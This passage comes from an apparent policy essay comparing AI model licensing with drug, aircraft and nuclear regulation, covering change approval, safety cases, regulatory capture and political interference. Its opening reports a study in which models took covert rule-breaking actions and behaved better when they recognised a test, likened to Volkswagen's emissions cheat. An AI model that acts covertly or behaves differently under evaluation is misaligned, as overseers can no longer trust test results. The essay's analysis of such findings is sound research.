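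This ability matters only if it changes what the model does, and another experiment suggests that it can. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule (Schoen and colleagues, 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made them less aware. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

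Volkswagen exploited a similar weakness in the approval of cars. Its engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers caught the company by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. An AI regulator could likewise study a model in real use, but only after letting people use it. It could also examine the model's internal workings, though Carpenter and Ezell thought it an open question how much such methods could reveal about large models.

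### Seeing development and enforcing the rules

Approval before release also leaves out what happens inside the company. An abandoned drug can sit on a shelf without doing much harm, but a thief can copy an unreleased model and use it. The developer may also use the model internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets without releasing it to customers. A rule that applies only to release would not cover that use.

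To limit early risks, drug law requires a company to file its plans before it tests a drug on people. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that an AI law might require approval for large training runs or for the data centres that host them. Officials would have to judge a model before it existed, or while its abilities were still changing. The rule would therefore be more useful for making a developer protect the model's weights than for predicting what the model could do.

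A regulator must also know whether companies have done the tests it ordered, which is hard even with drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had completed 26 of the 85 required follow-up studies five years later. American government agencies watch banks much more closely, and employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI regulators have nothing comparable, and developers have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

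The size of training runs has made secret development difficult, because a run may need a large data centre whose owner can see how much computing power a customer uses. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this let regulators find frontier developers and roughly predict what their next models could do. Both tasks become harder when abilities improve through methods other than larger training runs, such as giving a model more time to reason about each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding in 2024 although it was probably well below the computing threshold in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that year.

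A licensing system may not be able to bind developers abroad at all. Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks a country can regulate how people use AI within its borders, but that the difficulty of verifying compliance weakens any attempt to control development at the global frontier. Drug regulation offers some hope, since Europe tightened its weaker rules over time instead of causing American standards to fall. But a foreign company must apply to the FDA before selling a drug in the United States, whereas people anywhere can download a foreign model.

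### How existing rules treat changes

The FDA sorts changes to a drug by how much they could matter. A new active ingredient needs a new application. A new indication or an important change to the formula needs an approved supplement to the existing application, and a new indication normally requires new clinical evidence. A company can make some smaller changes 30 days after notifying the FDA, and can strengthen a warning on the label at once. The company lists the least important changes in an annual report.

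The FAA calls a change to an aircraft minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on safety. Manufacturers can approve minor changes by a method the FAA has accepted. All other changes are major and need the FAA's approval. Boeing kept amending its 1967 certificate for the 737 in this way. When another company alters the design, for example by turning passenger jets into freighters, it gets a supplemental type certificate, which makes it responsible for showing that its change is safe. The supplemental certificate has no close equivalent in drug law and is the best precedent for customers who modify an AI model.

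Reactor owners may make many changes without the NRC's prior approval. *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59, on eCFR) requires approval if a change would alter the licence's technical specifications or have any of eight effects. Four are more than minimal increases in the frequency or consequences of accidents, or in the likelihood or consequences of equipment malfunctions, that the plant's safety report has already analysed. Two are the possibility of a different type of accident and of a malfunction with a different result. The other two are exceeding or altering a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, and departing from the report's method of analysis. The owner must keep a written evaluation of why each change did not need approval and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

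The last of the eight would be valuable in an AI law because it would prevent a developer from switching to an easier test and then reporting that its model had become safer. The clause on new types of accident would also cover a change that gave a model a dangerous new ability without improving its results on existing tests.

These rules all depend on the company recognising that a change is important. A rule like the NRC's would have required Boeing to explain in writing why it didn't repeat its failure analysis after making MCAS more powerful, but the engineers who underestimated the change could have written that explanation.

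### Approving changes in advance

The maker of a medical device normally needs fresh permission from the FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the device contains AI, the maker can use a predetermined change control plan, a newer method that lets it get permission for a set of future changes when it first applies. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan describe each change, explain how the company will develop and test it, and assess its benefits and risks. If the company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application.

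One such plan covers Caption Health software that uses ultrasound images to estimate the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The FDA had already cleared the software when the company asked to add a plan in September 2022, and the agency agreed in February 2023. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software*, the company may train the software on more data, add new ultrasound views, improve how the software runs its core algorithms and make it faster. Caption Health trains, freezes and tests each new version before release, and the software does not learn while hospitals are using it.

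One of the tests compares the software's estimates with those of expert cardiologists:

typical error = √(average of (software's estimate − expert's estimate)²)

When the software uses several views, the error must stay within 9.2 percentage points. In a study of 186 patients from three hospitals, the original version's error was 7.21 points with the best available view. An update could therefore be noticeably worse than the original and still pass this test, though the plan includes other tests. A company that keeps using the same test data can end up fitting its software to that data, so the plan requires some new data each time and limits how often the company may reuse a set.

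Another company has used its plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original. It also could not do worse than the previous version in particular groups of patients, which a fixed limit alone would not prevent. These plans are still unusual. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices the agency authorised in 2024 had one.

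In June 2026 the FDA added the category it had created for Caption Health's software to its permanent rules. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) explains that competitors can now use a less burdensome application route, but must document their planned changes and give users a version history. Planning changes in advance works here because the software has one task and experts can judge how large its errors are. The developer of a general-purpose model could promise that an update would not make the model better at designing viruses, but could not list everything else the update might change.

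### One model, four steps

Suppose a developer wants to release a general-purpose model in January, after tests find that it offers little help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Every week the developer adjusts the weights to correct mistakes. In March a vaccine company fine-tunes the model on its unpublished research into viruses. In April the developer adds a tool that lets the model operate laboratory robots. If Congress copied one of the existing approaches, these steps would need new approval as follows.

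| Step | Drug rules | Aircraft rules | Reactor rule | FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January release | Yes, for stated uses | Yes | Yes | Yes, together with the plan |
| Weekly update | Yes, if new weights count as a new active ingredient | No, if it has no appreciable effect on safety | No, if it has none of the eight effects | No, if the plan covers it and it passes the agreed tests |
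| Vaccine company's fine-tune | Yes, if the company sells the altered model | Yes, in the vaccine company's name | Yes, if it makes a known danger more than minimally worse | Yes, unless the plan covers it |
| Laboratory tool | Yes, if the developer sells it as a new use | Yes | Yes, because it could cause a new type of accident | Yes, unless the plan covers it |

Drug rules are the worst fit for a developer that updates its model every week. It would have to file 52 applications a year, and if each review took 30 days, the developer would finish four more versions before it could release the first. It would probably combine its changes into a few large releases, which would delay corrections to safety problems. The aircraft and reactor rules avoid this by letting the company handle small changes itself.

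The fine-tune is hard to regulate under every approach. If the vaccine company does it on the developer's computers, the developer can test the result or refuse the job. But if the developer has published the weights, the vaccine company can do it alone, and a regulator may never find out. Even a vaccine company that wanted to comply might not know how to test whether a model could help someone make weapons.

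### Testing for named dangers, and testing again

A regulator that looks only for particular dangers does not need to approve every use. Amodei's plan lists four, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The January review would not cover whether the model gives good legal advice, and most weekly updates would need only a quick check. This makes approval practical for a general-purpose product, but it leaves out harms that are not on the list, including ordinary ones such as fraud and disasters that nobody has foreseen. Officials could lengthen the list, but each addition would slow approval.

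Approving a model for named dangers still requires a rule for when to test it again. A rule based on computing power is easy to state but increasingly hard to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing used to produce artificial training data or to repeat a failed run. If a model keeps learning while people use it, all its use might count as training. The vaccine company's fine-tune and the laboratory tool would use very little computing power, so a computing threshold would miss the two most dangerous steps in the example.

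Regulators could instead require a full test whenever a model's abilities rise by a set amount. The developer would run a short test on each version to find out whether the long one was necessary. The choice of baseline matters a great deal here. Suppose that a 10% rise in a score triggers a full review and that each weekly update adds 1%. If the developer compares each version with the one before, it will never trigger a review, yet after a year the score will have risen by:

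1.01^52 − 1 ≈ 68%

Comparing each version with the last one that passed a full review would trigger another full review in the tenth week. The reactor rule is vulnerable to this kind of drift because it measures each change against a safety report that already includes earlier changes.

A trigger based on dangerous abilities would also give a developer a reason not to look for abilities that would bring it under the law, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn. Requiring the short test for every version would help, provided somebody outside the company chose the test, but it would still miss any ability the test did not measure.

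### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the law to companies than to models, an approach called entity-based regulation. Their example covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. They compare such developers with banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later.

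The law would then no longer need to define what counts as a new model. A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and would also report any decision likely to increase the danger substantially. It would probably have to report the January release and the laboratory tool, whatever it called them, but would not have to report the weekly updates. The rules could also cover things that no test of a model reveals, such as how well the developer guards its research secrets and whether it checks its staff for spies.

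The approach does not in itself give anyone a veto. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe possible rules ranging from disclosure to supervision as close as that of a nuclear plant, without choosing between them. A government could require a licence to operate as a frontier developer, but officials might be reluctant to revoke it because that would hurt customers who depend on the company's harmless products. A milder version described in Lawfare would require all frontier developers to obey the rules of an industry body, with a right of appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court.

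California's SB 53 already works mainly through duties on developers. Singer and colleagues explain that it relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and lets the state check their claims. Singer and colleagues hope this will give lawmakers better evidence for later rules. Drug law developed in a similar order, as Carpenter and Ezell observe. The federal government could remove drugs from the market from 1906, but could review them before sale only from the 1930s. The advocacy group ARI objects that no existing law requires developers' practices to be adequate for the risks. If the first serious accident is a catastrophe, a government that was still collecting evidence will have waited too long.

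Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models made by companies below the spending threshold. The vaccine company would be one such company. As methods improve, a company might also spend $200 million to match a model that cost $2 billion two years earlier. The threshold spares small companies an expensive burden, but it rests on the assumption that the largest spenders will continue to pose the worst dangers.

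### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The company must write the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. Britain has long used safety cases for nuclear plants, and it began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The NRC's Part 53 is similar in that applicants must work out for themselves how their designs could fail.

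*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments an AI developer could make that a model is safe. The simplest is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. For a more capable model, the developer might argue that its controls would stop any attempt, or that the model can be trusted not to make one. The January model could rely on the first argument. The vaccine company's fine-tune might invalidate that argument by teaching the model how to alter viruses, and the developer would then have to show that its controls were good enough. A safety case therefore gives a better reason for a new review than a change in the weights does, because it identifies the facts the original decision depended on.

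A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after a fuel leak, and all 14 people on board died. A public inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. A false assumption would be hard to catch in an AI safety case, since most of the people qualified to challenge it work for developers. A safety case also covers only systems whose developers are required to write one, in the settings they describe, so it would not apply to a copy that someone else had modified.

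### Approval by sector

The remaining option is to require approval for specific products that contain general-purpose models, but not for the models themselves. The FDA would review medical devices, and the FAA would review software that helps fly aircraft. Each regulator already knows its field and can assess whether a product works for a stated purpose, as the FDA did with Caption Health. In the example, the January release would not need approval.

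The weekly updates would still cause a problem if a hospital device relied on the developer's model, because each update would alter an approved medical product without its maker having done anything. Either the developer would have to keep an old version running unchanged, or the maker would need a change plan that covered another company's updates.

Rules about use can also apply very widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a 2025 Texas bill that would have required companies to write an assessment whenever AI could materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans, health care and the like. On their reading, a business that advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. The bill would have imposed compliance work on many more companies than a law for a handful of frontier developers.

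Yet sector rules would miss the dangers that most worry supporters of licensing. Criminals would ignore the rules, as Anderljung and colleagues argued. A tendency to deceive people arises during training, and a hospital or bank that buys the model may have no way to detect it. No sector regulator would see the model while only its developer was using it.

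## Whether licensing concentrated industries and political power

A regulator of frontier models would deal with a few large companies. Critics fear that those companies would end up controlling the regulator, or that politicians would use it against companies they disliked. Economists have studied the first danger for decades, and much of their work builds on an article by George Stigler.

### Why an industry might want regulation

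Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article is now the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although it never used the phrase.

An industry could ask the government for cash instead, but a subsidy attracts new companies, which take a share of it. A rule that keeps newcomers out lets the existing companies keep the gains. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. Voters put up with this because each loses so little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million households $2 a year and earns five companies an extra $40 million each. No household would spend an evening studying the rule to save $2, but each company can afford lobbyists.

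Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were taking business from the railways. States allowed heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them, where the railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from them, and where the roads were better. Texas and Louisiana set a load limit of 7,000 pounds for lorries that served two or more railway stations, and 14,000 pounds for those that served only one and so did not compete with the railway.

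Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit fits airline entry best among the American licensing regimes. The airlines asked for the 1938 law, and Stigler cited the Civil Aeronautics Board's refusal to admit any new trunk airline as evidence. But drug companies fought the 1962 amendments. The aviation industry asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s, though largely because accidents were scaring away customers. The 1954 nuclear law opened a government monopoly to licensed companies.

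ProMarket (2021) concedes that Stigler's theory has trouble explaining why regulation begins or ends, because industries have often opposed new rules. A company's support for a rule is also weak evidence of regulatory capture. Stigler would expect leading AI companies to ask for licensing, but sincere worry about their products would lead them to ask for it too. The effects of a rule are therefore better evidence than the lobbying that preceded it.

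### Small drug companies after 1962

*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) measured how the FDA's rules affected drug companies with research budgets of different sizes. Like Grabowski and colleagues, Thomas used the trend in Britain to separate the effect of the American rules from worldwide causes. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest had only moderate declines, and apparently gained overall because they faced fewer competing drugs and sold more of their own.

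The comparison with Britain cannot rule out every other cause, since small American companies may have cut back for reasons of their own, such as difficulty raising money after thalidomide. The comparison is still the most direct evidence that approval regulation helped large drug companies at the expense of small ones. But it is not evidence that the large companies had captured the FDA, since they had opposed the law that helped them.

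Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, explains how a regulator with no wish to help large companies can do so anyway. In Carpenter's model, the agency watches evidence of harm build up during a review:

*X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*)

*X*(*t*) is the harm observed by time *t*, *μ* is the product's true danger, *z*(*t*) is random variation and *σ* is the size of that variation. The agency can delay approval to gather more evidence, but if it approves a dangerous product, it cannot recover its reputation. It therefore waits until the benefit of approval exceeds both the apparent danger and the value of learning more.

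After *t* months, the typical error in the agency's estimate of *μ* is *σ*/√*t*. If *σ* is 3, the error is 3 after one month and 0.5 after 36 months. If reviewers know one company's earlier products well enough to start with the equivalent of nine months' evidence, they reach an error of 0.5 in 27 months. The company gets a shorter review even though its new drug is no safer than an unfamiliar company's. In Carpenter's model, this can happen even if the company's safety record is somewhat below average.

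The model also produces early-entrant protection, meaning that the first products for a disease get approved faster than later ones. Patients without a treatment press the agency to approve one, but the pressure eases once it does. A better drug that arrives later may therefore wait longer. Large companies benefit if they tend to enter new markets first, and any delay hurts them less because they have other products to sell.

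*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested these explanations on 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Unlike most earlier studies, it included drugs that the agency had not approved. Familiarity and early entry accounted for as much as 70% of the large companies' advantage in approval times, and familiarity alone for 30–55%. The researchers found no consistent link between faster approval and signs of political influence, such as lobbying budgets. One weakness is that they had to treat refused and withdrawn drugs as still awaiting a decision.

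*Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Zucker and others, 2010) covered 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. Later entrants waited longer, and an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with 3.6 more months of review. The pattern depended much more on the disease than on the company, which fits pressure from patients better than industry capture of the regulator. It seems to have grown stronger after the 1962 law and not to have changed with the 1992 fee law.

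Regulators' mistakes may also affect large and small companies differently. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, models a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does and decides how long to experiment before applying. When experiments are short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large companies and to reject good ones from small companies, but the pattern reverses when experiments are long. Helping small applicants could therefore correct the bias in one industry and worsen it in another.

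### New medical devices

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that the first company into a medical device market spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in the approval process than the companies that followed. That implies about 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimated that the delay cost more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

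Technological novelty explained little of the difference. Devices range from heart valves to breast implants, so the FDA and the company first have to work out which tests would be convincing for a new kind. After the agency published guidance on nine kinds of device, approval times for later entrants fell by 6.1 months, or about 40%, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. In Stern's 2014 conference paper on the same data, which covered approvals from 1977 to 2007, the share of companies short of money was 25–52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

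A new AI regulator would resemble the device reviewers at first, because there is no agreed test for loss of control. The first large developers to apply would bear most of the cost of settling the tests. Later applicants could benefit if the agency published what it had learned, but they would have to work out the methods again if it kept them private, as the White House did with its voluntary framework in August 2026.

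The best evidence of what happens when rules loosen also comes from devices. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) compares types of device that the FDA moved to a less strict class with similar types that it moved later or not at all. Rogers cites an industry survey in which companies spent an average of $75 million on approval in the strictest class and $24 million in the middle one. When a type moved from the strictest class to the middle one, the number of companies entering the market with no previous device applications rose by 600%. When a type moved from the middle class to the lightest, that number rose by 72%, and the price of outpatient procedures using those devices fell by 32%. Small and inexperienced companies increased their innovation most.

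Serious injuries did not rise significantly after the first kind of move and fell after the second. Rogers thinks this was partly because the second move also removed a legal defence, which made companies easier to sue. But the devices were established types, such as soft contact lenses and ventilator tubing, whose dangers doctors already knew. The results support relaxing approval once a product's risks are understood, but they provide little evidence about products whose worst failures nobody has yet seen.

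### Many drug companies, two large airliner makers

The drug industry's history suggests that approval regulation does not inevitably leave a few old companies in charge. By 2009 more than 4,300 companies were working on new drugs, according to Munos (2009). Only 261 organisations had won approval for a new drug since 1950, and 32 of those had existed throughout. The rest had failed, merged, been acquired or been created by a merger. Backfisch (2018) found that small companies' share of both research projects and new drugs rose between 1989 and 2010. *Chronological Analysis of First-in-Class Drugs Approved from 2011 to 2022* found that small and medium-sized companies created 49% of the drugs that worked in a new way from 2011 to 2014, and 62% from 2019 to 2022.

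These companies often sell or license their drugs to larger ones that can pay for the final trials and marketing. Regulatory licensing encourages this division of labour by making trials so expensive. Patents make it possible, because a small company can show a buyer its molecule without losing the rights to it. The pattern has weakened. IQVIA's *Emerging and established biopharma renegotiate the value of clinical innovation* (2019) reports that small companies launched 55% of the drugs they had originated in 2013–2018, up from 41% in the previous five years. Evaluate's *Biotech Sponsors Dominate 2024 FDA Approvals* credits biotechnology companies with almost two-thirds of that year's approvals. These companies still depend on investors. In 2025 their initial public offerings raised $3 billion, the least in ten years, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma funding dropped 20% in 2025*.

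Thomas compared the years around 1962, so the later growth of small companies does not contradict those findings. Biotechnology and venture capital created new opportunities that small companies could take despite the law. Nobody knows how many more companies there would have been under looser rules.

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, and development cost and scale explain more of this than certification does. Three other American companies once made large jet airliners. Convair gave up in the 1960s after heavy losses, Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. All three had obtained type certificates for jets that then failed to earn enough. Airbus entered the market with loans from European governments.

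The Canadian company Bombardier later got its C Series jet certified, in 2015 and 2016, but the project had nearly bankrupted it. In 2017 Boeing persuaded the Commerce Department to propose duties of almost 300% on the aircraft. A trade commission rejected them, but Bombardier had already agreed to give Airbus control of the programme for almost nothing. Boeing, an incumbent, did seek government protection in this case, but through trade law instead of safety rules. Mitsubishi, by contrast, struggled with certification itself. It had to rearrange the electronics and wiring of its regional jet to meet safety requirements, and in 2023 it abandoned the project after 15 years without getting the jet certified.

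Four companies supplied almost all of America's commercial reactors. US orders stopped in 1978, and one of the four reactor businesses eventually became part of Westinghouse. State support had helped create the industry, since Westinghouse and General Electric gained much of their early experience on naval reactors. Patents mattered less than they do for drugs, because the few customers who could buy a reactor wanted a supplier with a record of building them.

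Licensing probably limited suppliers more in nuclear power than in the other two industries. As with light aircraft, the cost of getting a design approved is hard to recover from a few sales. NuScale reportedly spent $500 million on developing its design and applying for approval, which would come to $5 million a reactor over 100 reactors but $250 million a reactor over two. The same safety rule excludes more companies when the market has few orders. The NRC's rules, written for water-cooled reactors, raised the cost further for newcomers with other designs.

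Carpenter and Ezell suspect that concentration makes approval regulation feasible, and their reasoning also applies here. It was easier for Congress to regulate four reactor makers closely than it would have been to regulate four thousand.

### Who pays for the review

The three agencies pay for reviews in quite different ways.

| Agency | Who pays for the review | Relief for small or new companies | What applicants still pay for |
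|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for drugs | Mostly drug companies, through application and annual fees | Waiver for a small company's first application, and no application fee for rare-disease drugs | Laboratory work and trials |
| FAA, for aircraft designs | The public, through general taxes and taxes on air tickets and fuel | No fee for certifying an American design | Prototypes, tests and the company's own compliance staff |
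| NRC, for reactors | Applicants by the hour, and existing licence holders through annual fees | Lower hourly rate for advanced reactors, caps on some fees, and separate federal grants | Design, tests and safety analysis |

The FDA's application fee of about $4.6 million would take 23% of a $20 million yearly research budget, but less than 0.05% of a $10 billion one. A waiver removes this disadvantage for a small company's first application, but the company must still pay for the same trials as a large one.

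Large manufacturers also have an advantage in aircraft certification, even though the FAA charges no fee for it. Delegation can favour incumbents more than a fee would, because a company like Boeing can have its own authorised employees make many of the findings that a design meets FAA standards, while a small company may have to wait for FAA engineers or hire authorised consultants.

Public money has made the most difference in nuclear power, where it has paid for some of the evidence as well as the review. The Energy Department agreed to contribute more than $200 million towards NuScale's design and licensing work, and up to half the cost of TerraPower's first plant. Such grants offset some of the incumbents' advantage, but they give an advantage to the companies that officials choose. A fee waiver open to any small company avoids this favouritism but covers much less of the cost.

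Fees also explain less about regulatory capture than critics suppose. Boeing pays the FAA no certification fees, but FAA managers sided with the company against their own specialists. The NRC gets most of its budget from the companies it regulates, yet those companies complained for decades that it was too strict.

### Emergency contraception

The FDA's decisions about emergency contraception are the clearest example of politicians overruling the agency's scientists. Plan B is a pill that can prevent pregnancy after sex and works best if taken within a day or so. The FDA approved it in 1999 for sale by prescription. In April 2003 its maker asked to sell it without one, which would help women get it in time. Social conservatives objected that easier access would encourage teenagers to have sex, and some regarded the pill as a form of abortion.

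That December the FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour of the change, but the agency refused it in May 2004. Steven Galson, the acting head of the FDA's drug centre, said the company had too little evidence about how girls under 16 would use the pill without a doctor. GAO investigated and called the process unusual. The officials who would normally have signed the decision disagreed with it, and Galson signed it instead. Some officials said their superiors had told them the outcome before the scientific reviews were finished, but the superiors denied this. The argument about age was also new for the agency. This was the only application to drop a prescription requirement that the FDA refused between 1994 and 2004 after its advisers had recommended approval.

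Senators Hillary Clinton and Patty Murray then held up the confirmation of President George W. Bush's nominee to lead the FDA until the agency acted. In August 2006 the FDA allowed sales without a prescription to women aged 18 and over. Supporters of wider access had also sued, and in 2009 Judge Edward Korman of the federal court in Brooklyn found that political pressure had influenced the FDA's decisions. He ordered the agency to lower the age to 17 and reconsider its other restrictions.

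The interference continued under President Obama. In December 2011 the FDA was ready to remove the age limit on a one-pill version, but Kathleen Sebelius, his health secretary, ordered it not to. The law gives the secretary the power to approve drugs, but secretaries normally leave those decisions to the FDA, and none had publicly overruled the agency on a drug before. Obama supported the decision. In April 2013 Korman called Sebelius's order "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent" and ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. The government dropped its appeal in June, and the FDA approved the one-pill version for sale without a prescription or age limit.

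The manufacturers wanted the wider sales but had to wait ten years for them, so this was political control by both parties without capture by industry. The episode was unusual, since most of the thousands of decisions the FDA made in those years interested no politician. Politicians might interfere more often with an AI regulator, because every frontier model answers questions about politics, and presidents and their opponents would care how it answered them.

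### The president's power to dismiss regulators

Congress tried to protect some regulators from this kind of pressure by creating commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

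The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who use it. An agency uses executive power when it writes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them in court. The dissenters replied that the Constitution mentions no power of dismissal and that independent agencies had existed since 1887. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection from removal because of its "distinct historical tradition".

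The *Slaughter* ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the NRC also writes binding rules and decides licensing cases, so its commissioners' statutory protection from removal probably cannot survive a challenge. Trump had already dismissed one of them in 2025. Members of a new AI commission would be just as easy to remove, and they could not argue for an exception based on a long history like the central bank's.

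A president has always been able to dismiss the head of the FDA or the FAA at will, so their record is a better guide than the NRC's to how independent of the president an AI regulator would now be. On that record, a president who cares about a particular product can delay it for years, but presidents seldom try.

Congress can still require procedures that make interference harder. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote. For example, if a commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to act, at least one member of the other party has to agree.

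The effect of a four-vote rule depends on what happens when the commission cannot get four votes. If blocking a model takes four votes, the developer can release it by default, and a president cannot easily use the commission against a company. If permitting a model takes four votes, two members can keep any product off the market. A president could also stop every approval by dismissing the two members from the other party and leaving their seats empty. The rule therefore protects less well against political misuse when the law requires permission before release than when it lets officials stop a release.

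### Courts, advisers and foreign regulators

Courts corrected the emergency-contraception decisions, but the main lawsuit took eight years. That was too slow for women who needed the pill in the meantime, and would be far too slow for an AI model that its developer expects to replace within a year. Anthropic negotiated with officials and got Fable 5 back after 18 days, sooner than most lawsuits could have finished.

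Political pressure can also come through the courts. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas suspended the FDA's approval of the abortion drug mifepristone, 23 years after the agency granted it. The Supreme Court kept the drug on sale, and ruled in 2024 that the doctors and groups who sued lacked standing.

Korman could compare the FDA's reasons with its treatment of other drugs because the agency had to explain its decisions and keep records. The advisers' vote gave him further evidence that the decision was unusual. But an advisory committee cannot bind an agency, and the FDA also overrode its advisers when it approved aducanumab, which they had opposed. Committees are most useful when another body with its own power, such as a court or Congress, is willing to act on their advice.

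Foreign regulators are harder for an American president to influence than domestic ones, but they protect Americans better against a bad approval than against a wrongful refusal. They grounded the 737 MAX after American regulators had approved it. British pharmacists could sell emergency contraception without a prescription from 2001, which let Americans see how another country managed it but did not help get the pill onto American shelves.

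Separate approvals also favour companies that can afford several applications. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* compared American and European decisions on medicines for rare diseases. Among those the FDA had approved, small companies' drugs had 71% lower odds of also getting European approval than large companies' drugs. Some small companies may never have applied in Europe, so the figure does not show that the European regulator treated them unfairly.

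### What coexistence with democracy can prove

The United States has licensed drugs, aircraft and reactors for decades and still holds competitive elections, so a power to refuse products does not inevitably lead to despotism. Narrower complaints still hold, since approval rules hurt small drug companies and presidents of both parties let politics decide who could buy a medicine.

These precedents also offer little evidence about products that are themselves a source of political power. Officials who kept Plan B behind the counter harmed the women who needed it, but gained no new means of winning elections or watching their opponents. A president who favoured one aircraft manufacturer would enrich its owners, but would not gain a way to monitor what people said. Nuclear power is a closer precedent because related technology can produce material for bombs, but the government kept nuclear weapons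 for itself and licensed companies mainly to generate electricity.

A frontier model can write software and propaganda, search through intercepted messages and do the work of many employees. Officials who decided which companies could release such a model would have some influence over every industry that used it. They might also gain influence over the newspapers, campaigns and lawyers who would normally expose an abuse. The checks that eventually made Plan B available without a prescription worked partly because the FDA didn't control the people who carried them out.

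If only a few developers can build frontier models, they will hold much of this power whether or not the government licenses their products. A law with hearings and deadlines may also restrain officials who would otherwise act informally. But the claim that politicians could be trusted with licensing needs evidence from a technology that influences politics.

Broadcasting is a better test of that claim, and its record is mixed. The Federal Communications Commission has licensed American radio and television stations since 1934, and many of them have criticised presidents freely. But in the 1960s Democratic officials used the commission's rule on balanced coverage to harass conservative radio stations. In 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating Watergate, President Nixon told aides that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. Challengers, some with ties to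 Nixon, soon applied to take over the Post's two Florida stations. The Post kept both licences, but its publisher, Katharine Graham, later wrote that defending them cost more than $1 million.
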